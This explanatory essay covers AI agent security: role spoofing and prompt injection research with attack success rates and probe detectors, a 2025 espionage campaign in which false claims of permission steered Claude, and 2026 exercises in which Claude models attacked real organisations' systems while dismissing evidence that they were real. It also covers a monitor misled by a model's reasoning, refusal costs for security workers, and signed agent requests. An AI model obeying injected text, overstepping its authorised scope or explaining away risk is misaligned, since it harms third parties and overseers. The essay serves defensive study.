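A chat window shows a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's requests, the model's reasoning and replies, and the output of tools, such as a web page or email that an agent has opened. Software puts reserved markers at the start and end of each message and labels it with the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool".

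Only this software can produce a reserved marker. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, which don't count as a marker. A model could therefore always identify the sender of a passage by going back to the last marker and reading the role next to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network, far smaller than any commercial model, can apply this rule.

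The role matters because developers train models to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output. A model should use the facts in a web page but not follow instructions in it.

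A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to send out a company's recent internal messages. Attackers don't need to choose a victim, because one page with hidden instructions can affect any agent that opens it.

Some prompt injections try to persuade the model to ignore the order of priority among sources of instructions. Role spoofing instead exploits that order, using hidden text that imitates a message from the user. A model that mistakes the text for a real user message obeys it because users are entitled to give instructions. Following the order of priority more strictly doesn't protect a model that has misjudged the source.

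Training models on the instruction hierarchy has still helped a lot. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that such training raised a version of GPT-5-Mini to the maximum score on one fixed set of prompt injections. But most tests report only whether an attack worked. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that these tests don't show whether the model misidentified an instruction, resolved the conflict wrongly, or made the right decision but failed to carry it out.

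### Text that sounds like the user

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the first of these failures by looking inside models. It uses the term "role confusion" for cases where text imitates a role and gains that role's authority.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally at each token. For training data, they took passages of ordinary web text and marked each one in turn as coming from the system (the developer), the user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply or a tool. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only from what the markers changed inside the model. It could then estimate which role the model was assigning to any new token.

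Ye and colleagues found that the way a message was written affected the probes' ratings more than how it was marked. They applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four openly available models, with the users' messages marked as tool output. Depending on the model, the probes still rated the messages 76–88% likely to be the user's, and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's.

The probe's rating of how strongly a command registered as the user's also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, only the text around the hidden command varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest ratings and 70% in the group with the highest. Simply stating that the user had written the command could raise the rating, much as a display name was enough for Ash.

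That result is a correlation, and the surrounding text could have influenced the model in some other way. Another experiment gives better evidence that style itself matters. Ye and colleagues took harmful requests and added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model normally acts on without question. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when a second model rephrased the same arguments in a different style. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

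Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist familiar attacks by recognising their patterns, without reliably identifying where the text came from. This conclusion may be too broad, because they probed only four models, all much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

### The same request from two sources

Edelman and colleagues could not see the internals of the commercial models they tested, so they compared how each model behaved when the same request came from different sources. The comparison is necessary because a model may refuse to forward a security code no matter who asks, in which case its refusal doesn't show whether it correctly identified the source of the request.

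The experiment used AgentDojo, a research environment in which agents do simulated office work and attackers try to divert them. Each model was tested on more than 100 random pairs of tasks, one for the user and one for the attacker. In the control runs, the real user asked for the first task and then, once the model had finished, for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task. The attacker's task arrived in a tool's output, in text that imitated both a user's request and the layout of a conversation.

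The score is the success rate in the injection runs divided by the rate in the control runs. It would be 0% if a model always recognised the true source and 100% if the source made no difference.

| Model | Carried out the task for the real user | Carried it out for the tool's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
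| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Opus 5 has the highest ratio, slightly more than 100%, even though it left most of the attacker's tasks undone. Out of 1,000 such tasks, it would carry out about 297 when the request came from a tool's output and 286 when it came from the real user. Its caution seems to have depended on what the request was and hardly at all on where it came from. Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 obeys attackers more readily than users, since a ratio of 100% is within the margin of error.

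The ratio measures how well a model distinguishes its user from a tool, not how much harm an attacker could do. Sonnet 5 has a much better ratio than Opus 5, but it carried out more of the injected tasks (43.2% compared with 29.7%) because it was more willing to do them for anyone.

Some of AgentDojo's attacks are obviously malicious, so a model has reason to refuse them whoever they come from. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a simpler test that drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of 24. A typical task was to read an email and add the meeting it mentioned to a calendar. The pool also included tasks that would be harmful if an attacker requested them, such as paying an invoice into an outside account.

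Five of the six models in this test carried out the attacker's task at least 98.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, at 72.5%, but its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3%.

### What the attacker could insert

Edelman and colleagues assumed that the attacker could insert any text except genuine markers into a tool's output, and that every character would reach the model unchanged. This assumption favours the attacker more than AgentDojo's standard settings do, because those settings rewrite some characters in a tool's output before it reaches the model, which can spoil an imitated layout.

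The researchers repeated the AgentDojo test under stricter conditions with two of the models. Under the standard settings, GPT-5.4's ratio was still 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Opus 5. When they switched to another common data format and rewrote any quotation marks and line breaks in the attack, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

The assumption therefore raised the ratios somewhat but doesn't explain most of the effect. The developer's choice of format also matters, since Opus 5 was safe in one and vulnerable in the other. How the remaining four models would do under either format is unknown.

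### Two shortcuts that usually work

Edelman and colleagues use two shortcuts to explain why such capable models don't follow a simple, reliable rule. A model can infer the sender from content, because a short request usually comes from a user and a block of data from a tool. It can also look for the nearest text that resembles a marker for the start of a message, whether or not the marker is genuine. Both shortcuts nearly always give the right answer in ordinary conversations, so ordinary training does little to favour the correct rule over them.

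To separate the effects of misleading content and imitated markers, the researchers showed models a conversation and asked whether a particular phrase had come from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content but no imitated markers, while others had imitated markers around random web text, which gave no clue to the sender. Imitated markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't establish a fixed balance between the two for any model. They do help explain why an attack that combines both is so effective.

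The researchers then trained a very small model from scratch to see how the shortcuts develop. After training on normal conversations, imitated content fooled the model but imitated structure did not. Next, they trained it on attacks with imitated content, paired with correct responses. It learned to resist those attacks, but imitated structure now fooled it. An attack that combined the two worked only slightly less often after this training than before.

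The small model had switched from relying on the words of a message to relying on the role written at its start. It treated the role the same way whether the marker next to it was genuine or imitated. It could not have learned the difference at this stage of training, because none of the examples contained imitated markers, and so trusting imitations would have produced the same answers as ignoring them.

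Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, showed a similar gap. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy to resist imitated content and another to resist imitated structure, then tested both on attacks excluded from training. The table shows the share of questions about the sender that each version answered correctly.

| Test | Original model | Trained against imitated content | Trained against imitated structure |
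|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked perfectly against the attack it targeted and did little or nothing against the other. This could explain why commercial models that resist many prompt injections still fail against role spoofing, although the experiments can't show which attacks those models' developers used in training. Edelman and colleagues accept that training a model on both kinds might stop all the attacks they studied, but they expect a model trained on a collection of special cases to remain vulnerable to new attacks.

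Models may also trust tools too much. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that they do so because, during training, a search result or a program's output is usually more reliable than what the user believes. A model might then follow a tool's text even after correctly identifying its source. The paper found that simple changes to the prompt helped with some models and tasks, but argues that developers shouldn't each have to work out their own.

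### Comparing the model's estimate with the truth

The software that runs a model can identify the true source of every message because it inserted the role markers. Edelman and colleagues use this to detect role spoofing, by checking whether the model is processing part of a tool's output as though the user had written it. This is like checking a browser's reported time zone against its IP address, except that one of the two things compared, the message's source, is certain.

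The obvious way to learn the model's estimate is to ask it who sent each passage. In 1,000 test conversations containing attacks, this exposed every attack on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. But the extra questions take a lot of computing power, and an attacker can tell the model to answer them falsely. When the attacks included such an instruction, questioning exposed only 25% of them on Qwen and none on Gemma.

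A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's internal numbers, not its answers. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether each token belonged to a tool's output. The training conversations contained no attacks and had only random tokens between genuine markers, so the probe could not learn from style or meaning.

For each tool output, the detector computes the score

$$s = \max_i \; P(\text{not from a tool} \mid h_i)$$

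where *h_i* stands for the model's internal numbers at token *i*. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the output. Taking the highest probability instead of the average prevents an attacker from hiding a short injection in a long, harmless page.

On both models, the detector could catch more than 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, with no false alarms. It did better than probes trained directly on examples of attacks and the best of more than 100 probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues, who had left detection as an open question.

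The detector raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean runs and conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700. At that rate, a service handling a million clean conversations a day would flag about 1,400 of them, so a developer would want a much larger trial before letting the detector block anything automatically.

The detector also can't catch an injection that works without impersonating anyone, such as text that the model correctly attributes to a web page but obeys anyway. The detector needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it without the developer's help. Edelman and colleagues tested it on two open models and did not report how it performs against attackers who design their text to evade the detector.

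Other researchers have tried to make the true source harder for a model to overlook, for example by attaching a role signal to every token or giving each role a separate stream. They report better resistance to prompt injection, but Edelman and colleagues say those researchers did not test their designs against imitated markers.

### Defences in products

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes probes, already used in some products, that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer an "auto mode" with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Where both are used, an attack has to get past a check on what the model reads and another on what it does.

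Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attackers who could refine their methods. The table shows the results with extended reasoning turned on. The added safeguards were the probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

| Setting | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
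| Coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

The model looks safer in the first two columns than in the last. In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in a third of them. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely have so many tries or know their target so well, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. In the browser test, the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario.

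OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the new model resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are based on attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

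Both companies also used attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, and OpenAI reports 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because the companies used different sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. For an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports a rate of 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0%.

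Opus 5 fell for fewer than 1% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test but every one in Edelman and colleagues' simpler test. The two tests measured different things. Anthropic counted attacks that led to harmful actions, which a model can refuse because they are harmful. In the simpler test, many of the tasks were ordinary requests that a user might make, and the attacker could insert text freely. Anthropic's low rates show that the model is good at avoiding recognisable harm, but not how well it can tell who is speaking.

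The companies still consider the problem unsolved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still considers prevention impossible in general but finds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

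If he is right, the check on outgoing actions is especially valuable, because it can stop a dangerous action after the model and the probes have both misjudged the source. It is less likely to catch an action that looks routine, such as forwarding an email, when the only problem is that the user never asked for it.

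## False claims that an action is authorised or only a test

Role spoofing makes a model mistake a stranger's text for its user's. But an agent that knows who its user is can still be wrong about whether the user is entitled to give an order, or whether the order will affect anything real. Security work raises both questions, because a hired tester and a thief do much the same things to a computer system, and the difference is whether its owner agreed.

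In 2025, spies falsely told Anthropic's Claude that they had permission. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had attacked real organisations during exercises that their instructions wrongly described as cut off from the internet.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

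The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the hands-on work, at times performing several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

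The pretext worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could see how long and how intensively the group was working, which was better evidence than anything the operators said about themselves.

Critics objected that Anthropic published no technical evidence, such as network addresses or code samples, that others could use to investigate the attack. They also asked why Chinese state hackers would run a secret operation through an American company's monitored service when they had plenty of Chinese models available. The lack of evidence is the stronger objection, because it leaves outsiders no way to check who was responsible. The 80–90% figure is also uncertain, since Anthropic inferred it from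 activity patterns and could see only the work that went through Claude. The account of the pretext is more reliable, because the operators made their claim to Anthropic's own model, although Anthropic did not publish the conversations.

### Exercises that reached the real internet

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. It added a fourth in a fuller study that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding no other cases as severe.

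All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified Irregular as the testing partner and reported that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity.

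| Model | How it explained its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| An internal research model | Parts of a complete replica of the internet | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
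| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of a system and read one person's private information |

No attacker planted the false statement about internet access, so the incidents show how agents weigh evidence about their situation even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

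### How the models discounted the evidence

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It found real websites, some with defences against automated sign-ups, and security companies' scanners examined the package it published. It treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. At one point it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet" and then acknowledged that going ahead would not be acceptable if the internet were real. But it concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

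Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the instructions, and anyone who has been told that a scene is staged will read realistic details differently.

Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to excuse in other experiments, in which Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, but with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real more often, with the rate rising from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Explicitly stating that the system was live and not a replica stopped the model from attacking that target, but in 22%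 of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

When Anthropic interrupted another replay to ask for a probability, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. More generally, when the model admitted some chance of real harm, further questioning led it to say it was certain there was none 56% of the time, and to stop or limit its actions only 7% of the time. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger's system is far too great a risk to take to complete an exercise, so the model had reason to stop even on its own estimate.

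The model's confidence also grew as it worked. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since reading it.

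The research model tested whether its internet connection was real and found mixed evidence, with genuine security certificates but also replies that seemed too fast. It counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same pieces individually counted 66%. The model eventually stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

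By contrast, Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission, because the company was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic tested which of these beliefs mattered by adding information to the replays.

| Added information | How often Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
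| A notice on the system prohibiting access | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference. Opus 4.7 rarely looked for that evidence, and raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it always admitted that nobody had.

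### How Anthropic judged the incidents

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. In September, it withdrew that assessment and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and for recklessness, meaning they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Examining Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

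Anthropic calls the incidents serious but not a new kind of failure. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. An independent check is valuable because Anthropic is judging its own models, and it has agreed to give the evaluation group METR wide access to carry out that check.

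Flaws in the exercises were partly to blame. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with clear permission to give up without penalty, the model always gave up soon after losing its target. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises properly would have prevented all four incidents. However, a false statement about internet access doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

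Training may have contributed too. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also left some exercises about respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training and now considers that a mistake.

Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't measure how often they would make the same mistake on the real internet.

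Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also made a safeguard less effective. Anthropic ran the transcript through an AI monitor for dangerous behaviour, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. The reasoning contained repeated claims that nothing was real, and the monitor had treated them as true.

### A claim that costs nothing to make

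A claim of permission is a very poor sign of trustworthiness by Bacharach and Gambetta's test, because a thief can type it as easily as an honest tester can. The evidence that would prove permission, such as a contract or the system owner's consent, is usually outside the conversation, and a thief can forge a copy if the agent asks for one.

A claim that the situation is only a simulation is even harder to disprove. A good simulation is supposed to look real, so an agent that believes it is in one can explain away any realistic detail. The agent can still compare the consequences of being wrong. If it stops because it mistook a simulation for reality, someone has to rerun an exercise, but if it carries on in a real situation, it may harm people who never agreed to take part.

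Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, covers both kinds of claim. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the best response to all of them. A stated reason can therefore make Claude more willing to help, but some requests are too dangerous to grant even if very few of the people making them mean harm. Claude should check approvals for consequential actions against other information and be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. It should also be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. Mythos 5 did the opposite a few months later, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

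OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from June 2026, makes users responsible for having explicit permission to test any system they don't own. Approval to use OpenAI's models for security work doesn't give them that permission. A customer's verified identity therefore doesn't show whether a particular target has consented.

### The cost of refusing honest security workers

Refusing every request that would be harmful without permission could keep a model from being deceived, but it would also block security workers, who need to find weaknesses before criminals do. Many of them already face frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

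OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced security work that could also help an attacker. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. With the filters around the model removed, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained for vetted security workers, completed 95.0%. The requests were unusually sensitive, so these figures don't show how often the general model refuses everyday defensive work.

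Suppose 1,000 people tell a model that they are authorised testers, and ten of them are attackers who are lying. The model would help all ten attackers if it believed everyone, and turn away 990 honest testers if it believed nobody. The claim can't help it tell the attackers from the honest testers, because all 1,000 people make it. If a check outside the conversation passed 95% of the honest testers and 5% of the attackers, only about one in 1,900 of the people who passed would be an attacker, though about 50 honest testers would still be turned away.

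### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both verify security workers in advance and then loosen some safeguards for them. At the start of December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered three levels of access.

| Level | Who can apply | Work covered | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported weaknesses | No default limit | Two days |
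| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide details such as their business registration number. Those seeking Red Team access for their own testers must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government. From December 15, even Defense users will need a phishing-resistant login method, which makes verified accounts harder to take over.

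Anthropic prohibits even verified users, at every level, from carrying out extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it). Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems, and a firm that tests clients' systems needs separate approval. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. This monitoring matters because sustained activity exposed the espionage group.

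OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions, and Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their activity and requires them to make legal declarations about their work. Since September 1, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys. OpenAI says on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

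A state-backed group might still get Anthropic's Red Team access. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An intelligence service could probably arrange all of this, much as North Korean programmers passed background checks under borrowed identities. But this would take far more effort than typing a false claim, and Anthropic could withdraw the access as soon as it noticed a problem.

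Verification also excludes some honest people. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may refuse organisations if it can't confirm their identity or if they could be forced to share their access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A legitimate tester may therefore be unable to qualify because of the country they are in.

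Checking users' identities would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because the people running the exercises were entitled to run them but were wrong about the internet connection. Better-behaved models may help, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released on November 5, describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI also advises customers to run security work away from the open internet and to enforce the list of permitted systems through the software's settings. A network rule that blocks every address outside the exercise applies whether or not the model thinks the exercise is real.

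## Signed requests and bound credentials in place of inferred trust

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet web browser. At a user's request, the agent can find a product and buy it through the user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, so nothing in its requests distinguished the agent from a human customer.

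If agents signed their requests with a cryptographic key, websites could recognise them without guessing from the browser's name or the movements of the pointer. Signed messages can also record what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. An imitator without the key can't produce a valid signature, however well it copies the customer's location or device. But a signature shows only that someone with the key signed a particular message, and a shop or customer often needs to know more.

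### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it, as Amazon's conditions of use require. According to the letter, Perplexity refused, and within 24 hours of Amazon blocking the agent, it released a version that got around the block.

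Amazon argued that it can't monitor or restrict risky agents if it can't see them, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet with prompt injections. It also complained that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option. Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* (Bort and Bellan, 2025) reports Perplexity's position that an agent acting for a user has the "same permissions" as the user. If so, the agent would have no duty to announce itself.

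Compatibility partly explains why Comet disguises itself as Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave often use Chrome's user-agent string too. Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome and should display pages in the same way. But if Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity also evaded a block aimed specifically at its agent, which compatibility doesn't explain.

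So far, the courts have disagreed about who was entering Amazon's computers. On March 9, 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, put the order on hold before it took effect.

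On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes a person who gains access without authorisation, and the court held that the person gaining access was the user and the agent was the user's tool.

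That distinction is less clear technically than legally. Amazon's lawyer argued that the agent stops working without its connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be the only one acting. Educated Guesswork replies that the agent could work without the connection if Perplexity put a smaller model on the user's computer. But it also warns that a browser's maker could use the browser to send requests the user never asked for. As with the hosted laptops, a site can't tell who is directing the traffic just because it comes from the right computer.

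The court kept its ruling narrow, saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

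Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what was on Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

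### What a digital signature proves

To sign messages, a person or company generates two linked numbers: a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which they share. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if someone changes the price in a signed order from $90 to $900 or moves the signature to another order.

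The user never reveals the private key to the site, so a phishing page can't collect it as it could a password. Observing many earlier signatures also doesn't help an attacker produce a new one.

An attacker could still copy a whole signed message and send it again, so signed messages usually include an expiry time, and often a random number that the recipient accepts only once. The recipient also needs a reliable way to check who owns a public key, since anyone can create a pair of keys and label it "Amazon".

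### A signed request from an agent

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is applying signatures to automated visitors. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a design in August. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. A request to a shop would work as follows:

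1. The agent's provider publishes its public key at a secure web address that it controls.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers at least the shop's web address, the time of signing and an expiry time, and the request normally states where to find the public key.
3. The shop fetches the key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop can attribute the request to the provider's address and apply its own rules, such as allowing the agent to browse but not to buy.

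An agent could keep Chrome's user-agent string so that pages display properly, and still identify itself by signing its requests. Compatibility would then no longer be a reason for agents to go unidentified. A well-behaved agent could also change its internet connection without losing its reputation, and an impostor couldn't gain that reputation by copying the agent's name or browser.

Request signing does much less against an agent posing as a person, because that agent can leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major state that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is human, automated or evasive. Web Bot Auth would have given Perplexity a good way to identify Comet's agent, but Perplexity could still have chosen not to use it.

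The protection a signature gives also depends on what it covers. If it covers only the shop's address, someone who intercepts it could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for a payment. They also advise agents to sign the particular page and type of request. Covering the contents of a form takes a further step, which the draft leaves optional because most automated visits only read pages, but a shop taking orders should require it.

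Anyone who steals the provider's private key can sign anything. The provider can remove the matching public key from its list, but shops will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the list. The draft has no faster way to cancel the key.

### A signed permission to buy

A signed request identifies the agent's provider but doesn't show what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed permissions called mandates. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find white running shoes for no more than $120, and it finds a pair for $90. In the version Google announced, the shop signs the cart, committing to sell those shoes at that price. Her device then shows her the cart, and she approves it with a key stored on the device. The bank or card network receives a separate record showing that an agent took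 part and whether the customer was present.

The table combines this with a signed web request, for the same pair of shoes.

| What is signed | Who signs it | What the shop or bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| The request to the shop's website | The agent's provider | Which provider's key the agent used |
| The shoes, the price and the delivery terms | The shop | The shop made this offer and nobody has changed it |
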